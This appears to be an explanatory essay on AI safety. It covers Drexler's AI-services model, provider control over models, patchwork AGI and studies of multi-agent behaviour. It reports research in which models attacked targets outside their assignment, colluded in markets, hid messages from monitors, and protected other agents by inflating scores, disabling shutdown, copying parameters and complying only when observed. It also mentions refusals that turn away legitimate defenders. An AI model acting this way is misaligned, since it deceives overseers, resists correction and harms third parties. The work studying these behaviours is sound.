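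Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, raised a different problem in the discussion below Shah's summary. Someone might ask a planning service for a plan to cure cancer, and the service might return one that involved killing everybody and deceiving anyone likely to object. The service would have no ambitions of its own and would stop once it had delivered the plan, so the danger would come from carrying the plan out. Shah replied that developers should find such goals easier to notice and correct in a plan than inside an AI. This is probably true if someone reads the plan, but Dai was imagining a user in a hurry who passed it straight to other machines.

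Training may also fail to produce the bounded goal developers intended. Drexler accepts that AI systems may exploit mistakes in how people score them, or behave deceptively, but he regards these as engineering and governance problems that need not come with high ability. He therefore shows that a highly capable service need not seek power, but not that the services companies train won't.

### One project from plan to repair

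In January 2026, Drexler restated his view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay he edited from Claude's summary of his earlier articles. One paragraph begins, "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He means that AI developers are producing a growing supply of ability that people can divide up and assign to jobs, as they do with skilled labour. He accepts that someone may also build a unified agent with its own long-term goals. Whether people choose to use AI as a resource depends on how well that works on large projects compared with a unified agent.

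His alternative copies the way institutions already organise such projects. Suppose a coastal city wants protection from floods and has £2 billion to spend.

1. **Competing systems propose plans.** One suggests a barrier across the river mouth for £1.8 billion, another suggests higher banks for £1.2 billion, and a third suggests restored marshes with pumping stations for £900 million.
2. **Critics attack the plans.** One critic finds that the barrier would close the port for 40 days a year. Another finds that all the pumps depend on an electricity substation that would itself flood. The third planner adds a second power supply, which raises its price to £1 billion.
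3. **People choose.** AI advisers explain the trade-offs, and the city council picks the marshes and pumps.
4. **Specialised systems carry out the work within budgets.** A purchasing system may spend up to £200 million on pumps by a certain date but can't change their design. The design system can't spend anything.
5. **Monitors report.** Eight months later, they find that the ground under one pumping station is sinking. The council moves the station, using a procedure for revisions that was part of the original plan.

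The council makes perhaps a dozen decisions and leaves thousands of smaller ones to the machines. This avoids most of the delay in the earlier software repair example, where every step needed approval. Once the pumps are in service, an AI can switch them on within seconds of a flood warning, while the council can still take weeks to decide on a change of strategy. Drexler also expects the opposing roles of planners, critics and monitors to make collusion between them difficult.

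But the council depends heavily on what the AI systems show it. If all three planners overlook a better option, the council probably won't hear about it. The monitors can also measure spending and water levels more easily than whether residents like living beside the new marshes. In his 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions a similar worry of Christiano's, that AI services may be much better at raising a company's profits or a website's clicks than at providing real value to customers, because profits and clicks are easier to measure. Drexler's structure would limit what each machine could do for itself, but people could still use the whole structure to pursue a bad objective very efficiently.

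### Would one general system do better?

A safe arrangement won't last if people who ignore it get much better results. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine in large numbers into something that can compete with a single general agent.

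A good analogy from engineering supports Drexler's side of this dispute. As Alexander puts it, evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Each does its job far better than a body can. But mental work may not divide so easily. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo noticed that he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that this impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays.

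Ngo also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be cheaper to build them once. Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning, in which systems trained on a whole task have tended to beat those that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and general agents to overtake them later.

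Some problems also seem to require broad knowledge. Alexander's example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, for which there are few past cases to learn from. People planning one rely on common sense built up from thousands of other subjects. Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge and still provide a bounded service, just as a translator may know a lot of chemistry. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a system must be an agent. But a system with enough knowledge and reasoning ability to plan a nuclear defence could probably do many other jobs too, which makes it much less specialised than a tool like a crane.

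The system that assigns work to all the others is the most likely to become a general agent, because it would need to understand the whole project and follow it for months or years. Ngo expected Drexler to propose splitting this overseer into bounded services too, and thought the real disagreement was whether the divided version could compete with a single agent. The flood project needs something like an overseer, because the council has no time to turn "build the pumps" into thousands of separate orders.

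Companies may remove people from the top as well. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, shareholders may decide they don't need the executive. They might then give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising the value of their shares. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's own report predicts that senior people will keep control of strategy, because the stakes are high, speed matters less than quality, and they can judge the advice for themselves. That seems right for a city choosing a flood defence, but it's less convincing for a company whose competitors change their strategy every day.

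Drexler hoped that AI services could protect the world by the time anyone built a dangerous general agent. Dai asked where the time to prepare would come from, since somebody could assemble an agent out of services as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that such an agent might not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that Drexler would then have had no reason to discuss special defences against it at length. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments about timing weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Later experience supports Dai's view on this point, because programmers can now turn a language model into an agent with fairly simple software.

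### Did large language models refute Drexler?

The main criticism since then is that Drexler overlooked *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) recalls that his report gave the general impression that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In 2019, Alexander pointed out that Google's translation program and its Go program were two different AIs. Four years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services.

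Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about how much this weakened his wider account. One commenter argued that AI was becoming a single entity, since all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with no rival factions. The commenter added that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models rather than a market in small components. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service that did not coordinate with its copies or pursue long-term goals. He also said that a general worker can do a specialised job, as human assistants do.

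Ngo and Shah were partly addressing a different question from Drexler. They were right about the models, since general training beat separate training for each task, but Drexler was more accurate about how people would use them. Customers still mostly give AI particular tasks, and the many products that combine several models and tools are fair evidence for the view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The growth of agents since 2025 fits either account, because a company can give an agent a single repair to do or an open-ended instruction to make money.

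General models remove one of the safety benefits of specialisation. A program that can only translate is useless for planning a cyberattack, whatever its instructions, but a general model assigned to translation may be very good at planning one. The limits on what it does must therefore come from its training, its instructions, its permissions and the software that monitors it. Drexler's project structure can provide some of these limits, but the critics will be less useful if they are copies of the planners and miss the same mistakes. One commenter on the 2023 post suggested having models from different companies check each other. A copy can still be a helpful critic, since the same commenter had noticed that GPT-4 could often recognise rule-breaking in its own earlier answers when it saw them in a new session.

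### Several owners with the same opportunity

Even if no AI sought power, the people who controlled an important service might. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Dai observed that many AI services could be natural monopolies, and that many other services might depend on one of them. Whoever could alter that service might be able to redirect much of the world's AI work to their own ends, and several owners could have this power at once.

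For example, suppose 80% of the world's AI services use one company's language model, and 70% use another company's program for checking computer code. At least half of all services must then use both. Either company could corrupt most of the world's AI services, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage if it acted before the other. This could make the arrangement unstable, like the race between two AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because a company that feared an attack might attack first.

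Dai also described how a company might reach this position through ordinary business. It could sell AI services, keep its technology secret and spend the income on more research, as search-engine companies have done. It could then offer its AI to other firms as a chief executive and promise that all the firms using it would coordinate fairly with one another. Each new customer would make the offer more valuable to the rest, so a rival would find it hard to enter the market.

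Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that language models are a natural monopoly so far. The leading companies' models are closely matched, and customers can often switch. A company that corrupted its own service would also have to avoid detection until it was too late for anyone to respond. Customers who compared several suppliers' answers might catch it, but they might have very little time, because a company that runs its model in its own data centres can change it for every customer within hours.

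### What a cloud provider can control

A customer who uses AI as a cloud service never has a copy of the model, so the provider can record requests and look for signs of misuse, refuse particular subjects or customers, replace a faulty model for everyone at once, and shut down the service.

OpenAI used this control in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities on its own risk scale. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Ordinary customers can therefore use the model for other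 work while OpenAI decides who gets the advanced cyber abilities, a choice it would have lost by supplying the whole model to everyone.

Such a restriction, if strict, will turn away some people who are trying to repair their own systems, because many of the skills needed to attack a network are also needed to defend one. It can also miss attackers who divide a job into harmless-looking requests or spread the requests across several providers.

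Astra also relies partly on *classifiers*, separate programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't measure how often the public version would do this, but they show why theft matters, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

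Open-weight models can end a provider's control even if nobody steals its model. If they stay about four months behind the best closed models, as they have on average in 2026, one might match Astra's September abilities by about January 2027. The delay could be longer for cyber skills. Even so, restricting access to one company's model mainly gives defenders time to repair weaknesses.

Governments may try to extend that time by limiting downloads. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights. In practice, a ban would apply only to future releases, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. It would also make Chinese AI less attractive abroad, since one reason to choose a Chinese model is the freedom to run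 it without its maker's permission.

### When a supplier withdraws

A provider can cut off a business customer with the same control it uses to stop an attacker. Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the competing Grok models, bought Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 11 weeks to prepare.

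Cursor can probably survive this, because it also offers models from other companies and its new owner has its own model. But to replace a model it has built a product around, a company must test the new one on its own tasks, rewrite instructions that no longer work well and explain any loss of quality to its customers. Cursor's customers also depend on OpenAI indirectly, and some may not have known it. The case is a small, real version of "Silicon Blackmail", the fictional scenario in which three American companies threaten to withdraw their AI from Europe.

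Dependence on an AI provider is more serious when there are fewer alternatives or less time to switch. A hospital that used AI to read scans might need longer than 11 weeks to approve a new model, and it could lose its supplier through a bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a government order as easily as through a business dispute. The hospital could sign contracts with two providers, but this would help only if they didn't both rely on the same model or data centre. It could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup. No company could switch that model off, but it would be somewhat less capable, and the hospital would have to monitor and update it itself.

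## Could general intelligence emerge from a society of agents?

Groups of AI agents can already do some kinds of work better than a single agent with the same budget. But nobody has shown that a group can be generally intelligent when its members aren't. Groups do best when a task splits into separate parts, or when a program can score every attempt and pick the best one. They often do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the one before.

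### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI can reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents differ in their weaknesses, partly because developers give them different tools and different *scaffolding*, the software that guides a model through its work. Scaffolding that makes an agent better at legal research may make it worse at everything else. The *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that if agents with different strengths could pass work to one another, the network might have few weaknesses even though every agent in it had many.

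In the financial report example, a coordinating agent relies on three specialists. This shows that a group can have an ability that each member lacks, but not that the ability requires a group. The coordinating agent might be able to write the report alone if it had a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code.

Agents also need a way to find each other and exchange work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol is a standard for connecting agents to each other. Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 70, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

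Their economic argument is that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists wherever those are good enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs. A general model costs £1 per job, a specialist costs 5p but can do only 900 of them, and deciding where to send each job costs another 5p. Using the general model for everything costs £1,000, while sharing the work costs £195. If the general model's price fell to 10p and the other prices stayed the same, it could do everything for £100, while sharing the work would cost £105. The case for specialists therefore depends on the cost of handing work between agents as well as the price of the general model.

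This argument also explains only why companies would send easy jobs to cheap agents, which saves money on work the general model could already do. For general intelligence to emerge, the network would have to do things that none of its members could do alone.

### Why it might arrive unnoticed

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many companies has no release date and no single owner to test it. If the developers of the four agents in the example tested them separately, each might correctly report that its agent couldn't produce a financial analysis.

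General intelligence could emerge gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better coordinating program that uses the existing agents in new ways. Tomašev and colleagues add that the network may not need a coordinator, because agents could find and buy the skills they lack.

They suggest watching for three signs:

- **Tasks that only groups solve.** Networks of agents routinely do things that no member can do alone, across enough different fields to count as general ability.
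- **New kinds of collaboration.** Agents that haven't worked together before start to combine in ways that produce new abilities, and this happens more and more often.
- **Stable clusters.** Some agents keep exchanging large amounts of information and become a lasting "intelligence core" within the network.

Each sign could be misleading. A stable cluster might just be a popular supplier and its regular customers. A group might seem to have a new ability only because it was given more attempts, so observers would also have to test single agents with the same tools and budget. Each provider mostly sees its own traffic, so it may be that no one can see the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues accept that general intelligence may not emerge at a clear moment, in which case observers would have to track how groups' abilities change over time.

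### Has intelligence always been social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue more broadly that we should expect intelligence to come from groups. They call the idea of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their social groups. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. For example, a Sumerian accounting system could help run the economy even though the scribe who recorded grain for it didn't understand the whole economy.

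The history shows how little one person can do alone, and it resembles Hanson's point that humans beat chimpanzees mainly by sharing what they learned. But it's a weak guide to AI for two reasons. People had to organise because they couldn't enlarge their own brains, whereas a company can train a bigger model. The scribe was also generally intelligent before he joined the bureaucracy, while the patchwork hypothesis makes the harder claim that general intelligence can come from parts that don't have it.

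### Dialogue inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them helped to run. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two *reasoning models*, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the same problems to ordinary models, including close relatives of those two. The researchers then used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the text, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements.

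The reasoning models' text looked much more like a conversation. On the same problems, after adjusting for answer length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than the related model DeepSeek-V3 to ask a question and answer it, and about 21 points more likely to change perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with the objection that a molecule was not benzene. DeepSeek-V3 did not correct itself on that problem and got it wrong.

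To test whether this style improves reasoning, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They located an internal signal that is active at words such as "Oh!" in conversations and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the signal reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

They also trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output still came to include more questions and disagreements. In another test, they first taught one copy of a model to imitate dialogues and another to imitate a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of training on the puzzles, the copy taught with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy and the other about 28%.

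These results are good evidence that checking and challenging an answer helps a model reason. It's less clear that the benefit is social. Strengthening the signal also made the model verify its work and abandon failed approaches more often, which a person can do without imagining a conversation. The training experiments used small models and simple tasks, so the same methods might help larger models less.

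The study doesn't show that a society of separate agents would reason better, and Kim, Lai and colleagues don't claim that it does. Every "voice" came from one model, with the same trained parameters and access to everything written so far. Separate agents may have different information, misunderstand each other's messages or work for owners with conflicting interests. The researchers also take no side on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining one. If anything, the study is slight evidence in favour of a single model, which can apparently get some of the benefits of debate by itself.

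### Groups against single agents at equal cost

A fair comparison between a group of agents and a single model has to give both the same budget, because a group often wins just by making more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, gives an example. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, one agent answering once averaged 67.0%, five agents that debated averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, averaged 74.7%. Across the audit, groups scored about four percentage points lower on average than single models that had several attempts or a similar budget.

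Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the largest controlled comparisons, covering 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They tested a single agent against four kinds of group. In one, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, a coordinator directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the group combined both methods. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of group compared with a single agent. The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

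| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a group was almost zero (−0.3%), but it varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations, much as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues. There was little to divide in making a wall in Minecraft, which a single agent did in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. A group gave one agent the recipe to research and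 another the inventory to check, although any agent could do both instantly, and it used up its budget on messages about the work.

Groups also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once it succeeded about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. This was the best-supported pattern in the study, though the 45% threshold may not apply to newer models or other tasks. The small differences in software repair and computer administration could easily be due to chance, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

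Even the large gain in financial analysis is weak evidence for the patchwork hypothesis. The agents in each group were versions of the same model with different instructions, so the gain came from dividing the work rather than from combining specialist skills. The researchers also tested mixed groups of models on web research. Those with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups of only the strong model, while those whose agents worked as equals did 2 points better. But the mixed groups combined stronger and weaker general models, so we can learn little from them about groups of true specialists.

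### What gets lost in messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why communication can make a group worse. Suppose one agent reads a whole file and sends a summary to another. The summary can leave out something important, but it can't contain more information about the answer than the file did. In mathematical terms, if *Y* is the answer, *C* is everything the first agent can see and *M* is its message, then:

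**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that can see everything and use it perfectly therefore can't gain from working from summaries instead. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, though, so a group might do better if each agent reads a shorter piece.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of group on questions that need several linked facts, giving each side the same limit on total reasoning. The single agent generally did as well as the groups or better, except at the lowest limit. In one test, a single DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of questions correctly, while a chain of agents using the same model and limit answered 33.2%.

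Communication can help more when agents start with different information. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. They still have to share the information and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided clues among agents in an experiment, their debate did worse than random guessing among four options.

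Smaller studies also have mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with two to three times the computing power only matched a single agent. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a team of three beat a single agent on difficult mathematics problems when both used one model, but lost when both used another.

### When teams win

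The best evidence that groups of agents can outperform lone agents comes from long tasks that a program can score. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours each on 12 such tasks, including writing formal proofs and speeding up software. They compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, and kept the best result from each side. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one proof task, the best individual scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

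The number of attempts still matters, because the best of 100 results is usually better than the best of ten. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is:

**average + standard deviation × a**

The value of *a* grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.54 for ten to 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying points in a network, individuals averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the predicted best score from 100 attempts is about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so their predicted best score from only ten attempts is about 92. Sharing notes raised the average enough to make up for far fewer attempts.

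On this task, adding a second agent helped much more than giving one agent extra time. Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by 0.7 points. Using the same hours for a team of two raised it by 5.4 points, perhaps because a second agent could try a different approach while the first was stuck.

In all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, scores dropped when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that software teams used the fewest tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per agent when they had about eight agents. These results make it unlikely that simply connecting more agents will produce general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about markets, where most agents never have to talk to each other and prices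 can carry some of the information.

Wang and colleagues could pick the best result because a program scored every attempt, but a customer in a market often can't tell which of ten business plans is best. Agents would also have to work with unreliable strangers. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate caused a problem.

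### Will one stronger model be enough?

The rival view is that better models will make the division of labour unnecessary. General models have already replaced many of the separate systems Drexler expected, and groups of agents tend to help less on tasks that a single model can already do well. Wang and colleagues saw this when they repeated their experiment with a stronger model. If single models keep improving quickly, one might become generally intelligent before anyone works out how to get the same result from a network of agents.

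But people give better models harder work. A team that no longer helps with a short program may still help with a large one, where a single agent usually fails. Wang and colleagues compared teams using a small model with five separate attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, at the same total cost. The teams did better on four of the eight tasks. So a team of weaker models can still be useful when a stronger one is available, though the stronger model may well be the better choice.

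A network also can't make up for a weakness that all its members share. If every model is bad at learning from months of experience, for example, connecting 1,000 of them won't necessarily fix that. Outside tools, such as a database of what the agents have learned, might help, but a single agent could use them too.

It could also become hard to tell one AI from a society. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that copies itself to work on parts of a problem and then combines the results. A supporter of the patchwork hypothesis could call this a team, while a sceptic could call it one AI thinking about several things at once. If the original agent could already do any task a person can, the copies would make it faster, but general intelligence would not have emerged from the group.

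Even a generally intelligent agent would sometimes need information or permission from other agents. An agent arranging a shipment might be able to run a shipping company, but it would still have to ask a carrier how much space was left and whether it could book it. Stronger models may therefore remove much of the need to divide work by skill but still leave a large society of agents, each generally intelligent on its own.

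## How have groups of AI agents behaved so far?

In experiments, AI agents have divided up markets without being told to, exhausted resources they depended on, and broken rules to save other agents from shutdown. Changing the rules has sometimes helped a great deal. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a large, unplanned group and attacked another company. Most of the evidence comes from small, artificial tests, so it's a better guide to what such groups can do than to how often they will do it.

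### Three ways to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to pursue it. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this extra training failed only twice.

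*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though some of them could have done better without the others doing worse. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are examples. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available.

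*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms someone else. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. These programs were much simpler than today's agents.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own goal at others' expense. Making every agent obey its owner wouldn't solve this, since the owners may want incompatible things.

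### Dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-run companies would collude and whether rules could stop them. Each market had two companies and two products. In every round, both companies chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see up to 30 earlier rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes on their plans.

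The design follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose numbers show why collusion pays. Each company can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each product is:

**price = 100 − total output ÷ 2**

If both companies make both products, the lower-cost producer of each makes about 47 units and its rival about 27, so the price is about 63. If each company instead makes only the product it can produce more cheaply, it can make 60 units and charge 70. Its profit per round rises from about 1,444 to 1,800, and customers pay about a tenth more. The companies can reach this split without either proposing it, if each notices that profits rise when both specialise.

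The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The first did not prohibit collusion. The second added a written ban to each agent's instructions. Under the third, a monitoring program watched the market and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations. The table shows how far the companies went beyond the specialisation that ordinary competition would produce.

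| Degree of collusion | No rules | Written ban | Enforced fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% of runs | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Fines reduced collusion in every combination of models. This improvement probably depended on continued enforcement, not just on the agents knowing about the fines, because the monitor had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total.

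The test also favoured the monitor, because the monitor penalised companies for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers measured collusion with closely related figures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. For instance, two companies could keep making a little of each product while both restricted their output.

Real agents may also be able to communicate in secret. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The researchers had asked for a hidden message, so this is evidence that models can hide messages, but not that they are inclined to. It also suggests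 that overseers can't count on catching hidden messages just by improving as fast as the agents they watch.

Without rules, pairs of identical models colluded no more than pairs of different models. Identical pairs averaged 3.0 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 4, and different pairs averaged 3.2. Using a different supplier's AI from a competitor's therefore gave no protection against collusion in this market.

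In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) use the term *agentic alignment drift* for cases where agents that seem acceptable on their own cause harm together, a danger Tomašev and colleagues also warned of. The companies in the experiment were following their owners' instructions to make money.

### Sharing a fishery

Agents do poorly at the opposite task, in which people want them to cooperate. The usual test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. A group of agents shares a resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules:

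- The lake holds at most 100 units of fish.
- Each round, every agent chooses how much to catch.
- The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100.
- The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5, and the game ends after 12 rounds at the latest.

Five agents can safely catch 10 units each per round from a stock of 100, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Over 12 rounds, the group catches 600 units. If one agent takes 11 each round and nobody adjusts, the stock at the start of each round goes 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38. The stock is only 2 units short of 100 after one round, but the shortfall more than doubles every round after that. In the sixth round, the agents try to catch 51 units when only 38 are left. The group catches 293 units in total, less than half of what it could have had.

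Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in simulations of a fishery, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced models had a survival rate of only 54%. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more too, which made the resource collapse faster.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches, so greed may not be the main reason. It also cites a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues in which agents managed shared resources better when they had to explicitly consider future consequences. If poor foresight is the problem, more capable models might improve without any new rules. But foresight wouldn't be enough if an agent expected the others to empty the lake anyway.

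A shared resource can collapse because it is too small for the number of agents using it, even if they choose well. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, calculates what a single planner could have sustained in order to separate bad collective choices from shortages that no group could have avoided.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents make their own fishing laws. After choosing their catches, the agents discussed possible rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted. A law could punish excessive fishing, transfer resources between agents or expel a member. One version had just enough fish to sustain all five agents. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't support all of them.

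The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never agreed to pass them. Many people would want AI agents to hesitate before expelling one another, so it would be odd to call this simply a failure. The agents did sometimes sacrifice themselves or others, and the researchers could influence how willing they were to do so. Their reluctance therefore isn't a fixed trait of the models, and different instructions might produce a much harsher society.

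### Protecting another agent

Agents have also favoured each other when their users needed them to be impartial. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models routine jobs at a fictional company. In one job, an agent had to score 20 answers by another agent, which would be shut down if its score was too low. The answers were bad enough to fail. In another job, an agent had to delete files from a server, including one containing the other agent's trained parameters.

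Company records described how well the two AIs had worked together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The agent was not instructed to protect anyone, a point that Dawn Song, who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). It learned about the relationship only by reading documents it came across.

All eight models protected the other agent at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its parameters to another server, or followed the rules only when they believed someone was monitoring them. The highest rate was 99%. The models protected the other agent more often when the two had a good history, but they also did so when it had been uncooperative.

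*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* later repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and history. The effect went in the same direction in most tasks, but its size was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini again, possibly because Google had changed the model. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

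The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the agents did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This is good evidence against the most alarming interpretation, that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) reports that the original researchers don't take the behaviour as a sign of friendship or sentience. The models may have absorbed loyalty to colleagues from human writing, or their training to avoid causing harm may have generalised too broadly.

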